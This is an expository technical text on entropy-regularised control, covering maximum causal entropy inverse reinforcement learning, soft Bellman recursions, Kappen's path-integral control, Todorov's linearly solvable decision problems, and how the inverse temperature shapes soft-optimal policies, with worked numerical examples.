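Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour ran into a related difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain demonstrations, such as records of people driving. Many reward functions usually fit, and a common way to choose among them is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most random behaviour consistent with the data. In a random environment, the result depends on whether the entropy counts only the agent's randomness or the environment's as well.

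Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a trajectory into causal entropy and the randomness of the environment's transitions. Causal entropy is the randomness of the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it takes each one. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy".

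In the lottery, the coin toss has an entropy of log 2, worth 0.139 at β = 5. Counting it raises the coin's score from 0.5 to 0.639 and the probability of choosing it to 55%. This has a different cause from the 79% policy. Even an agent that knows it can't influence the coin would earn the entropy bonus, because the objective rewards randomness from any source. A KL penalty avoids the bonus if the reference distribution includes the environment's true probabilities, because those probabilities cancel.

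Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed maximising only the causal entropy. The ordinary conditional entropy of actions given states conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. An agent can't act on information it doesn't yet have, so causal entropy conditions each action only on the past and present. The distribution that maximises it follows the soft Bellman recursion in the Shannon convention. The log partition function of an action is its reward plus the average log partition function of the next states, and the log partition function of a state is the log-sum-exp of its actions' log partition functions.

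Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among methods that predict each action from the information already revealed, maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens. The guarantee assumes that the predictor knows the transition probabilities. It doesn't extend to methods that maximise another entropy and then sum over future states, as Ziebart's 2008 approach did.

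Using the wrong recursion can distort the inferred rewards. Suppose an observer sees a person choose the coin 38% of the time and knows that β = 5, that the sure reward is 0.6 and that losing gives no reward. The soft Bellman equation recovers the true prize of 1. The trajectory recursion gives a prize of only 0.63, because it is based on the assumption that the person expects to be lucky.

The recursions also respond differently to noise in continuous control. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, Ziebart and colleagues derive a closed form in which the size of the noise changes only a constant, so it doesn't affect the policy. Under the trajectory recursion, it does. If a deviation x from the target costs ½dx² and the noise has variance σ², the recursion divides the cost of the expected deviation by 1 + βdσ². When βdσ² = 1, the agent treats being off target as half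 as costly as it is, because it counts on the noise to push it back toward the target.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. The learned controller did better than the demonstrations, as measured by the true cost. A controller from maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal, did badly. The test shows the benefit of allowing for imperfect demonstrators, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of causal entropy, because the competing method didn't use the entropy of whole trajectories.

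### Keeping the environment fixed

Levine fixes this by requiring the trajectory distribution to use the true transition probabilities and the true distribution of starting states, and optimising only the policy. Working backwards from the last step then gives the soft Bellman equation. Levine identifies the procedure as structured variational inference, which approximates a difficult distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here the family consists of the trajectory distributions that some policy can produce. It can be restricted further, for example to policies that see only part of the state.

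The repair also fixes the problem with discounting. If the process stops with probability 1 − γ and earns nothing afterwards, the plain average of the next values is γV, as the discounted equation requires.

Rahme and Adams take a different route. They construct a new problem whose states are probability distributions over the original states. An action moves one distribution to the next with certainty, and its reward is the expected reward. The new problem is deterministic, so it has an exact partition function, but it has infinitely many states. They therefore approximate the partition function of a distribution by a product, in which each original state's Z has an exponent equal to the state's probability. The result is

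Z(s) ≈ Σ Π [ exp(βR(s, a, s′) + μ) Z(s′) ]^p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over actions, the product runs over next states, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition, and μ is their length penalty. A geometric average of the next partition functions has replaced an arithmetic one. For the coin, the arithmetic average of e⁵ and 1 is 74.7 and the geometric average is 12.2. The logarithm of 12.2, divided by 5, is the correct score of 0.5.

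Rahme and Adams present the product formula as an approximation, but it is exactly the soft Bellman equation in the Shannon convention, with the length penalty added. The deterministic problem that it approximates describes an agent that must fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose that a coin lands and the agent then bets on which side is showing. An agent that looks first always wins, while one that has already committed wins half the time. The product formula describes an agent that can look, so it is the better model of ordinary control.

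In what Arriojas and colleagues call the constrained problem, the agent may change only its policy. Their unconstrained problem also lets the agent change the transition probabilities and the starting distribution, with a KL penalty for doing so. Their first paper mostly concerns the unconstrained problem, for which the value is exactly minus the trajectory free energy. For very long trajectories, an eigenvalue calculation gives the solution.

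*Bayesian Inference Approach*, the follow-up paper by Arriojas and colleagues, uses the unconstrained solution to solve the constrained problem. They alter the problem so that the optimistic agent, after adjusting the transitions in its own favour, ends up with the true ones. They first multiply the probability of each next state by a factor proportional to exp(−βV(s′)), which exactly offsets the agent's shift towards high-value states. They then raise the reward of each action by the KL penalty for shifting the transitions back to the true ones.

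In the lottery, the altered coin wins only 0.67% of the time, and the optimist tilts it back to a fair coin. The altered coin's trajectory score is 0.137, and adding the refund of 0.363 gives 0.5.

A one-step lottery needs only one such adjustment, but in a longer problem the adjustment and the values of later states depend on each other. The algorithm therefore repeatedly solves the unconstrained problem and updates the biases until the divergence between the optimist's preferred transitions and the true ones is below 10⁻⁶ everywhere. Arriojas and colleagues have no proof that this converges, but it did in their tests.

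One test used a grid with a cliff, where the wind in six of the cells pushed the agent left 35% of the time and down 35% of the time. The penalty was 1 for every step and 5 for a fall, and β was 50. The agent greatly underestimated how often it would fall without the correction, but recovered the optimal policy with it. A further test disabled upward moves, and the corrected agent learned to use the wind to go up.

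Arriojas and colleagues contrast their exact mapping with variational methods, which in general provide only bounds. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because maximising Levine's objective, a lower bound on log Z, gives the exact soft value if nothing limits the choice of policy. When the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, solving the soft Bellman equation also gives the answer directly, without a series of unconstrained problems. The mapping is mainly useful for applying methods built for the unconstrained problem to the constrained one.

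### What remains of the partition function

Substituting the average next value into the formula for V gives the full soft Bellman equation for a random environment:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ π0(a | s) exp( β [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] ).

As with discounting, each state keeps its own partition function over actions and its own Boltzmann policy, and a policy's total loss is still the sum of its local losses. But the partition function is no longer a single sum over trajectories, because the recursion averages the log partition functions of the next states before the next sum over actions. Written in terms of Z, the recursion raises each next state's partition function to the power of that state's transition probability, so it is nonlinear. Discounting is a special case in which the process stops with probability 1 − γ, so the next state's Z has the exponent γ and stopping contributes a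 factor of 1.

It is possible to recover an exact sum over trajectories by removing luck from the return. At each step, take the soft value of the state that the environment actually produced and subtract the average over the states that it might have produced. Let L(τ) be the total of these differences along the trajectory τ. Multiplying the optimal policy's probabilities together gives the trajectory a probability of

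p0(τ) exp( β [ R(τ) − L(τ) − V(s₀) ] ),

where p0(τ) is its probability under the reference policy and the true transitions. In the lottery, winning has a return of 1 and luck of 0.5, and losing has a return of 0 and luck of −0.5. Both come to 0.5, which is why the optimal policy gives them equal probability. Since the probabilities sum to one, exp(βV(s₀)) is the average of exp(β(R − L)) under the reference. This doesn't help to compute the soft value, however, because calculating L requires the soft values of all the later states.

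### Averaging log Z in disordered magnets

Physicists face a similar choice of averages when a material contains frozen impurities. In some magnets, the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins varies at random from one sample to the next. The quenched average computes log Z for each sample and then averages over samples. The annealed average takes the log of the average Z, which amounts to letting the impurities move and settle along with the spins. By Jensen's inequality, the annealed value is at least as large as the quenched one.

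The annealed average matches the trajectory partition function exactly. Impurities that can rearrange themselves to lower the free energy correspond to chance outcomes that the agent can make more likely by accepting a penalty. The quenched average matches the soft value only loosely, because the order of events differs. Impurities in a magnet are fixed from the start, so the corresponding agent would know every chance outcome before it acted. An ordinary agent learns each outcome only after it has acted, so calculating its soft value alternates between averaging over outcomes and choosing actions. In the lottery, an agent that knew how the coin would land would have an average value of 0.679 over winning and losing coins, which lies between the soft value of 0.556 and the trajectory value of 0.772.

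Physics and control also have different reasons for averaging the logarithm. In a large magnet, log Z per particle is almost the same in every sample, but a few rare samples can dominate the average of Z. The quenched average, which is taken over log Z, therefore describes the sample an experimenter is likely to have. A controller averages the next soft values because its objective is an expected score, even if a typical run scores far from it.

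## When does the partition function make control a linear problem?

In a random environment, the trajectory partition function gives the correct value if the agent can change the environment's transition probabilities and incurs a KL penalty for doing so. Two families of problems meet this condition. In path-integral control, the controller pushes the system in the same directions as the random forces, with a penalty that grows with the square of the push. In linearly solvable Markov decision problems, the agent directly chooses the probabilities of its next state. In both families, the optimal cost-to-go is exactly a free energy over whole trajectories, and its exponential obeys a linear equation.

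### A noisy system with a quadratic control cost

Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, considers a state x that drifts at a rate b(x, t) while a controller pushes it with strength u and noise shakes it. In one dimension, the change over a short time dt is

dx = (b(x, t) + u) dt + dξ,

where dξ is a Gaussian kick with mean zero and variance ν dt. The controller minimises the expected value of

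φ(final x) + ∫ [ V(x, t) + ½Ru² ] dt.

Here φ is a final cost, V is a running cost for being in a bad state, and R sets the cost of applying control (elsewhere, R is a return). Only the control has a restricted form. The functions b, V and φ can be almost anything, so the system may be strongly nonlinear.

Let J(x, t) be the optimal cost-to-go, and write J′ and J″ for its first and second derivatives in x. In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

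−∂J/∂t = min over u of [ V + ½Ru² + (b + u)J′ + ½νJ″ ].

The term ½νJ″ comes from the noise. Kicks in opposite directions cancel on average, but their squares do not. The best push is u = −J′/R, which is downhill on the cost-to-go, and substituting it gives

−∂J/∂t = V + bJ′ + ½νJ″ − J′²/(2R).

The squared last term makes the equation nonlinear. Solving it numerically usually requires a grid over all possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

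Now substitute J = −λ log ψ, where λ is a constant still to be chosen. The derivatives become J′ = −λψ′/ψ and J″ = −λψ″/ψ + λ(ψ′/ψ)². Two terms on the right-hand side then contain (ψ′/ψ)²:

- the noise term contributes +½νλ(ψ′/ψ)²;
- the control term contributes −(λ²/2R)(ψ′/ψ)².

They cancel when λ = Rν. Multiplying what remains by ψ/λ leaves a linear equation,

∂ψ/∂t = (V/λ)ψ − bψ′ − ½νψ″,

with ψ = exp(−φ/λ) at the final time. In one dimension some λ always works. In several dimensions R and ν are matrices, the cost of a push is ½uᵀRu, and the terms cancel only if λI = Rν, where I is the identity matrix.

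Kappen credits the logarithmic transform to Erwin Schrödinger, who used it to relate classical mechanics to his wave equation. Kappen traces its first use in control to a 1978 paper by Wendell Fleming. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, remark that for more than thirty years nobody used the early results to solve a control problem. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, says path-integral control first appeared slightly before Kappen's work, in papers by Itami from 2001 and 2003 that sampled paths to solve deterministic problems.

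### An average over uncontrolled paths

The Feynman–Kac formula expresses the solution of such a linear equation as an average over random paths:

ψ(x, t) = average of exp( −(1/λ) [ φ + ∫ V dt ] ).

The average over uncontrolled paths starting at x is the trajectory partition function. The uncontrolled system replaces the reference policy, 1/λ is the inverse temperature β, and the return is minus the state costs. The control cost enters only through λ. Over one short step, the linear equation makes ψ(x, t) equal to (1 − V dt/λ) times the average of ψ over the next positions, which is the same recursion as for the trajectory partition function.

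Kappen also describes the average in terms of a population of drifting particles that disappear at a rate V/λ. The value of ψ is then the average of exp(−φ/λ) at the final time, with each lost particle counting as zero. A computer can estimate this by simulating the system forward in time, whereas the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is solved backward from the final time.

Suppose the state starts at x = 2 with no drift and no running state cost, the final cost is ½x², R = ν = 1, and one unit of time remains. Without control, the final state has mean 2 and variance 1, so the expected cost is 2.5. The average of exp(−½x²) over this distribution is e⁻¹/√2 = 0.260, so the optimal cost is −log 0.260 = 1.347. Without noise, the optimal cost would be 1. The optimal control at the start is −1, towards zero, and in this example it would be the same at any noise level.

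The optimal control can also be computed from the paths. In Kappen's formula, it is the average of the first random kick on each path, with each path weighted by the exponential of minus its cost over λ. If the paths that started leftward had low costs, the controller pushes left. Plain sampling can be inefficient, as Kappen's test with a barrier and two slits shows, but the formula needs no derivative of the cost.

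### Why noise sets the price of control

The cancellation happens because the control cost equals a scaled KL divergence. Over a step of length h, the uncontrolled system's position is Gaussian with variance νh, and a push u shifts the mean by uh. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions is u²h/(2ν). Multiplying it by λ = Rν gives ½Ru²h, which is exactly the control cost of the push. The controller therefore shifts the distribution of the system's random moves under a KL penalty, and the trajectory value is correct in that case.

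One remaining difference is that the controller can only shift the Gaussian, while the agent in the Gibbs principle can reshape it in any way. This restriction doesn't matter over a short enough step, because the cost-to-go is nearly linear across the small region that the noise can reach, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only shifts it.

Entropy-regularised learning normally lets the designer choose β, but the match fixes the temperature λ as the product of the noise variance and the weight on the control penalty, so a noisier system has a higher temperature. With enough noise, Kappen's controller facing two targets steers between them and chooses late. In several dimensions a single λ has to serve every direction, so control must be penalised less where noise is strong and more where it is weak. Kappen's longer paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking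 for optimal control theory*, describes the extreme case, in which a direction without noise allows no control at all. It also gives the example of an object pushed by a force. The force changes the object's velocity, so random disturbances may change the velocity too, but they may not displace the object directly.

### Choosing the next state directly

Todorov looked for discrete problems with the same property and presented them in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006). Each state x has a cost q(x). The passive dynamics p(x′ | x) give the probability of each next state if the agent does nothing. The agent may replace them with any other probabilities u(x′ | x), and each step costs

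q(x) + KL(u ‖ p).

Transitions that are impossible under the passive dynamics stay impossible, so the agent can't jump straight to the goal.

Todorov's smallest example is a fair coin that the agent may bias before tossing. Heads has cost 1 and tails has cost 0. Because the agent can bias the coin, this is in effect the earlier choice between two actions, and the best probability of heads is again e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.27. The lottery gave a different answer because the agent could not bias its coin.

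For problems with many steps, let v(x) be the optimal cost-to-go and z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of a state. Applying the Gibbs principle at each step gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′),

where the sum runs over next states. In matrix form this is z = Mz, where the entries of M are exp(−q(x)) p(x′ | x). The goal states have known desirabilities, so the others are the solution of an ordinary system of linear equations. The optimal agent moves to x′ with a probability proportional to p(x′ | x) z(x′).

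Policy iteration, a standard method of dynamic programming, solves a linear system to evaluate one policy, improves the policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In Todorov's class, solving a single linear system gives the optimal answer. Repeated multiplication by M, starting from a vector of all ones, also converges to that answer. In simulations on random problems, the number of multiplications needed did not grow systematically with the number of states.

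Dvijotham and Todorov show that every problem in this class can also be written as a deterministic problem with an entropy bonus, in which the agent acts by choosing the next state. The deterministic identity holds even though the problem looks random, because all the randomness comes from the agent's choices.

### Todorov's tests

Todorov first applied the method to shortest paths in a graph. The passive dynamics are a random walk along the edges, and every step before the destination costs ρ. The KL penalty for steering has an upper limit that does not depend on ρ, so for large ρ the cost-to-go divided by ρ approaches the number of steps to the destination. Todorov tested this on a 2003 map of the internet with 190,914 routers and 609,066 links. With ρ = 40, every estimate exceeded the true length by less than one step, so rounding down gave all the lengths exactly. The method ran about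 five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same task. Todorov did not compare it thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms, which would be a harder test.

Most decision problems offer a fixed list of actions rather than a free choice of next-state probabilities. Todorov embeds such a problem in one that allows the free choice. For each state, he solves a set of linear equations to find a state cost and passive dynamics that give every listed action its original cost. He then solves the resulting linear problem and, in each state, takes the listed action whose next-state probabilities are closest to the optimal ones.

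The test case was a 50-step problem about a machine whose condition ranges from 1 (best) to 100 (worst). The machine costs more to run as it deteriorates, and at each step the owner chooses one of ten levels of repair spending. The resulting policy cost 0.9% more than the true optimum, whereas a random policy cost 64% more. Todorov had no theoretical bound on the error. In the 2006 paper's grid world, the embedded problem's costs were lower than the true ones, which the paper attributes to the agent's larger set of choices.

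In a third test, a car had to climb a curved road and park on a hill. Todorov approximated the continuous problem on a grid of 101 positions by 101 speeds. The linear method reached an equally good controller in about a tenth of the updates that policy iteration needed, and a hundredth of those that value iteration needed. (Value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly.)

### Learning desirabilities from experience

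The linear equation also gives a learning rule for an agent that does not know p or q in advance. After seeing a move from x to x′ at cost q, the agent updates its estimate of z(x) to

(1 − η) z(x) + η exp(−q) z(x′),

where η is a learning rate that shrinks over time. Todorov calls this Z-learning. The agent can watch the system behave passively and still learn the values of optimal behaviour. Q-learning, the standard alternative, can also learn optimal values from other behaviour, but it stores an estimate for every combination of state and action and must search for the best action at each update.

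To compare Z-learning and Q-learning fairly, Todorov gave them equivalent problems on a grid with obstacles. In each state, the Q-learning agent could choose from a list of actions. One action had the optimal probabilities, and the others were shifted copies of it. All the actions had the same cost, so both problems had the same optimal cost-to-go. With learning rates tuned separately for each method, Z-learning approached the right values faster over ten repetitions. In the 2006 tests, the two methods were equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was faster on a larger one.

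The grid problem already belonged to the linear class, so we can infer little from the result about problems outside that class. Z-learning also does better when the agent acts on what it has learned instead of moving at random, but it must then correct for the difference between the two ways of acting, which requires knowing the passive dynamics.

*Path Integral Value Matching for Linear Quadratic Stochastic Optimal Control* (Liao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to continuous systems. Averages over complete paths have high variance, so the method splits the path integral into short pieces and learns each value from the next one.

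### Adding solutions together

A sum of solutions to a linear equation is another solution. Todorov uses this in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) to build new controllers from old ones. Take several problems with the same dynamics and running costs but different final costs gₖ, and let zₖ be their desirabilities. If a new problem has a final cost g with

exp(−g) = Σ wₖ exp(−gₖ),

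then its desirability is z = Σ wₖzₖ in every state. No further solving is necessary.

Suppose that from some state an agent can reach target A with desirability 0.2 and target B with desirability 0.05, so the costs-to-go are 1.61 and 3.00. If either target will do, the desirabilities add to 0.25 and the cost-to-go falls to 1.39, below that of either target alone. The optimal agent mixes the two original controllers in proportion to their desirabilities, which is 80% to 20% at the starting state. These proportions change as the agent moves, and 80% of runs from the starting state end at A. Adding desirabilities solves the problem of reaching A or B, but not the problem of reaching A and then B, or a problem whose costs are the sum of two others.

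The method extends the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, a standard control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. Its solutions come from a few ordinary differential equations, and Todorov mixed these solutions to solve problems whose final cost is not quadratic. With seven overlapping targets in a row, the mixture creates a flat region where the controller does nothing. Outside that region, the controller pushes the state back in.

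A larger example models a two-joint human arm with about 20 million discrete states. The solver needed about 30 iterations and less than two minutes, because noise can move the arm from any state to only about 50 others in one time step. A controller that combines two targets moves the hand to one or the other depending on where it starts, and can switch targets if something knocks the hand off course.

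### What linearity costs

Todorov regards the requirement that noise and control cause the same transitions as the most serious limitation. It excludes, for example, a boat whose engine pushes only forward in a wind that also blows sideways. The requirement also ties the penalty on control to the noise. Anderson, Das and Tanaka (2026), in *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control*, write that real systems rarely satisfy this condition, particularly in aerospace. An aircraft's controls serve mainly to fly a planned route, not to counter turbulence, so setting the relative penalties on its actuators from the turbulence has no physical meaning.

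Discounting makes the equation nonlinear, just as it invalidated the sum over trajectories. Repeated substitution still converged quickly in Todorov's tests, but the linear solver, the average over paths and the adding of solutions no longer apply because they all depend on linearity. Dvijotham and Todorov exclude discounted problems for this reason.

Numerical precision also limits this approach, because desirabilities shrink exponentially with cost and standard double-precision arithmetic stores exp(−746) as zero. On the router map with ρ = 40, the longest shortest path has 15 steps and costs a little over 600, so its desirability is still stored as nonzero. At ρ = 50 the path would cost more than 750, and the router's desirability would be stored as zero, the same as for a router with no route. A smaller ρ avoids this but eventually makes the path lengths inaccurate. A program can store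 v instead of z and take the logarithm of each sum directly, but then it can't use the linear solver.

Entropy regularisation alone does not make the control problem linear. Kim and Yang (2020), in *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control*, add an entropy bonus to continuous-time control without restricting the dynamics or the costs, and their equation stays nonlinear. In their model the state follows the average of the randomised controls, so its path is not random and there are no random paths to sum over. Their equation still contains a free energy, but it is defined at each instant rather than over whole trajectories.

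Dvijotham and Todorov keep the equation linear for one kind of disturbance that the agent doesn't choose. An opponent first shifts the transition probabilities, incurring a penalty for doing so, and the agent then responds. The exponential that makes the equation linear is then exp((α − 1)v), where a larger α means a stronger opponent. Their example is a car that gets more reward the higher it is, on a landscape with a tall steep hill and a lower gentle one. The car spends more time on the gentle hill when the second player is an opponent, and favours the steep hill when the second player is a helper.

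### Loosening the match between noise and control

Recent work mostly keeps the condition and studies how much can be learned from a nearby problem that satisfies it. For example, suppose the noise variance is 1 in each of two directions, and the control penalty is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The products of noise variance and penalty are 1 and 2, so no single λ fits both directions. There are several ways to repair this.

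| Repair | Prices | Noise variances | λ | Optimal cost after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the second price | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | Never above the true optimum |
| Reduce the second noise | 1, 2 | 1, ½ | 1 | Not above it, under a condition on curvature |
| Raise the first price | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | Never below the true optimum |
| Increase the first noise | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2 | Never below the true optimum |

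Anderson and colleagues study the last two repairs, raising the control cost and adding noise, both of which make the problem harder. Engineers have long used both with little discussion. Raising the control cost makes the controller push too little, and adding noise makes it too cautious. Many combinations of the two also satisfy the condition. The paper's method searches these for the lowest upper bound on the true cost, reusing one set of sampled paths for every candidate. So far it has been tested only on a simple linear system with quadratic costs.

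Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, instead makes the problem easier. The method, called control completion, adds fictitious control wherever the noise acts until the two match. Extra control can't raise the optimal cost, so the free energy of the completed problem is a lower bound on the true optimal cost. Simulating a real controller gives an upper bound, and no other controller can save more than the gap between the two bounds. Completion requires noise in every direction the controls can push, whereas the upper bounds of Anderson and colleagues require controls that can push in every direction the noise does.

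Chertkov applied this to a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points after a sudden loss of demand, such as a large data centre switching off. Noise acts at every point, but fast control acts only at the generators. With equal noise everywhere, a simple generator controller was within 2.8% of the optimum. With uneven noise the gap was 39%, and it fell to 1.2% when Chertkov lowered the penalty on control at the noisier generators while keeping the total penalty the same.

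The last two figures describe different problems because the control penalty is part of the cost function. The 39% may come from a loose bound or a poor controller, and we can't tell which from the data. The bound is also estimated from sampled paths, and this estimate tends to be too high, which can make it invalid as a lower bound. A rigorous confidence limit exists, but it was too loose to be useful at the low temperatures of these grids.

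Other 2026 papers show how much depends on the match. *Nonlinear Non-Gaussian Density Steering with Input and Noise Channel Mismatch* (2026) is about steering a whole probability distribution of states to a target distribution. The standard iterative algorithm converges from any starting point when noise and control share channels, but when they don't, the paper's modified algorithm has only a local guarantee, near the solution. Villanueva (2026), in *Path integral control in the complex plane*, extends path-integral control to complex-valued noise for quantum systems but still assumes an exact match. Patil judged in 2025 that nobody had satisfactorily removed the restriction, and these papers only bound or work around its effects.

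### Path-integral controllers in use

The most common practical form is model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. At each step, the controller simulates many noisy futures from the current state, weights each by the exponential of minus its cost, and averages their controls. It then applies the first part of the averaged control sequence and repeats the process. The simulations are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

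Patil lists many uses. Researchers have driven a small autonomous car aggressively with MPPI and flown a quadrotor through dense forest, where MPPI was safer and needed less computation than conventional predictive control. Others have used it to control robot arms, vessels sharing urban canals, and machines that make thin films on continuous rolls. A controller on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, ran 100 times a second with 30 to 50 simulations at a time. The robot climbed a box nearly as tall as itself and sometimes braced its body against obstacles, though nobody had programmed it to. Neuroscientists use linearly solvable decision problems to model how the brain plans routes.

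The controllers behind these successes may not be optimal for the costs their designers wrote down. Anderson and colleagues point out that one robotics implementation ignored its control cost, and that the driving system balanced added noise against added cost by trial and error.

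## What does the inverse temperature do?

Outside path-integral control, a designer usually has to choose the temperature. For example, an agent might choose once between rewards of 1 and 0, with a uniform reference policy.

| β | Expected reward | KL penalty | Soft value, KL convention | Soft value, Shannon convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 7.44 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
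| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.069 | 0.93 | 1.000005 |

When β is small, the agent stays close to the reference because the penalty for departing from it is large. Its KL soft value is then close to 0.5, the average reward under the reference. When β is large, the agent nearly always takes the better action, and the penalty is about (1/β) log 2, which tends to zero as β grows.

The Shannon value approaches 1 from above as β increases. At β = 0.1 the entropy bonus is 6.9, about thirteen times the expected reward, so the value of 7.44 mostly reflects the entropy of a nearly random choice between two actions. As β falls towards zero, the bonus grows without limit.

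Rewards enter the policy only through the product βr, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and halving β cancels it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the units of reward does not change which action is best. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), point out that a designer who rescales the reward has to adjust the temperature to compensate, and that a badly chosen temperature can ruin performance. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, whether in robotics or in language-model training.

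### Derivatives of the soft value

Every policy has some expected return and some total KL divergence from the reference, K, and neither depends on β. The policy's score multiplied by β is β × (expected return) − K, a straight line in β whose slope is the expected return. The quantity βV is the height of the highest line at each β, so its slope is the slope of whichever line is on top:

d(βV)/dβ = expected return of the soft-optimal policy.

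For a fixed policy, β times the expected return plus the entropy is a straight line in β, with the expected return as its slope. βV is the maximum of these lines over all policies, so it is convex in β, and its slope is the expected return of the soft-optimal policy. Raising β therefore never lowers that return. The argument doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so it holds with discounting and with random transitions. Where the partition function Z covers whole trajectories, βV equals log Z, and differentiating log Z with respect to β is how physicists obtain a mean energy, with return as negative energy.

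The product rule turns the left side into V + β dV/dβ, and V itself is the expected return minus K/β. Hence

dV/dβ = K/β².

The KL soft value rises with β because K is never negative. In the Shannon convention the derivative is −H/β², where H is the policy's total entropy, so with a finite set of actions the value falls. The derivative of the Shannon value with respect to the temperature 1/β is H, which is the thermodynamic rule that entropy is minus the derivative of free energy with respect to temperature.

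The second derivative of βV with respect to β is the rate at which the expected return improves as β rises. In a deterministic environment without discounting, this rate is the variance of the return under the Boltzmann distribution. Multiplying it by β² gives the heat capacity, the energy a system absorbs per degree of warming. In the two-action example, the variance is 0.197 at β = 1 and 0.000045 at β = 10, so raising β beyond 10 barely improves the expected return.

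With random transitions, the second derivative includes only the variance that comes from the agent's own choices. Each step contributes the variance, over the agent's choice of action, of the expected return that follows each action. The second derivative is the sum of these variances along the trajectory, averaged over trajectories. In the earlier lottery, where the agent chose at β = 5 between a sure 0.6 and a fair coin paying 1 or 0, it is 0.0024. The full variance of the return is 0.097, about forty times as large, because most of it comes from the coin.

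### Two errors of different size

People who add an entropy term usually still care about the original reward, so they may want to know how far the soft value is from the best achievable return and how much return they lose by following the soft-optimal policy.

Cen, Chen and colleagues bound both with a short argument in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020). With |A| actions, the entropy at each step lies between 0 and log |A|, so the discounted total lies between 0 and log |A| / (1 − γ). The soft-optimal policy has the highest sum of return and entropy bonus. Its return can therefore fall below the best return only by as much as the bonus it earns, which is at most

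log |A| / ( β(1 − γ) ).

The error of the soft value is at most log|A|/(β(1 − γ)), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and β = 10, this limit is 13.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so an error that large would be sizeable.

The error in the soft value is indeed of order 1/β. In the two-action example, doubling β from 10 to 20 halves the KL value's shortfall from 1, from 0.069 to 0.035. The loss in return shrinks much faster, from 0.000045 to about two billionths, because doubling β roughly squares it.

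Müller and Cayci prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that the lost return shrinks exponentially in β for finite, discounted problems whose reference policy gives every action some probability. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one in any state. The lost return then shrinks as exp(−Δβ), up to a factor that grows no faster than a fixed power of β. A lower bound has the same exponent, so the exponent cannot be improved.

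The 1/β bound is consistent with the exponential rate. If two actions differ in reward by Δ, the agent's expected loss is Δ / (1 + exp(βΔ)). For a given β, this loss is greatest when Δ is about 1.28/β, where it is 0.28/β. A designer who doesn't know the gaps between actions therefore can't rule out a loss of order 1/β. The loss decays exponentially only once β is well above 1/Δ, and in a large problem some gap is likely to be tiny.

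The proof treats β as if it were time. As β increases, each action's probability under the soft-optimal policy changes at the rate

dπ(a | s)/dβ = A(s, a) π(a | s),

where A(s, a), the advantage, is how much more return the agent expects from taking a first than from following the policy throughout. The KL charge doesn't appear in it. The same equation describes the natural policy gradient, a standard learning method that measures its steps by KL divergence, in the limit of very small steps and with no entropy term. Training that starts at π0 and stops early therefore passes through the same policies as an agent with a finite β.

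A large β can slow down learning. For a fixed learning rate, Cen and colleagues find that the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to β. At the largest learning rate their theorem allows, however, the error shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration whatever β is. Müller and Cayci balance the slowdown against the bias and obtain a total error that falls exponentially in the square root of the number of iterations. Earlier analyses, which used the 1/β bound, gave an error of order log k / k after k iterations.

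### Which optimal policy does cooling select?

Often several policies are optimal. As β grows in a finite problem, the soft-optimal policy approaches the optimal policy closest to the reference, as measured by the KL divergence in each state weighted by how often the policy visits that state. Müller and Cayci prove this, as do Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

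*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* includes a decision tree in which action 1 leads to two good endings, action 2 to one good ending and action 3 to one bad ending. At β = 0 the agent takes the three actions with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, in proportion to the number of endings. As β grows, the probabilities approach ⅔, ⅓ and 0, in proportion to the number of good endings. If the reference policy were instead uniform over the actions in each state, the probabilities would be ⅓ each at β = 0 and would approach ½, ½ and 0 as β grows.

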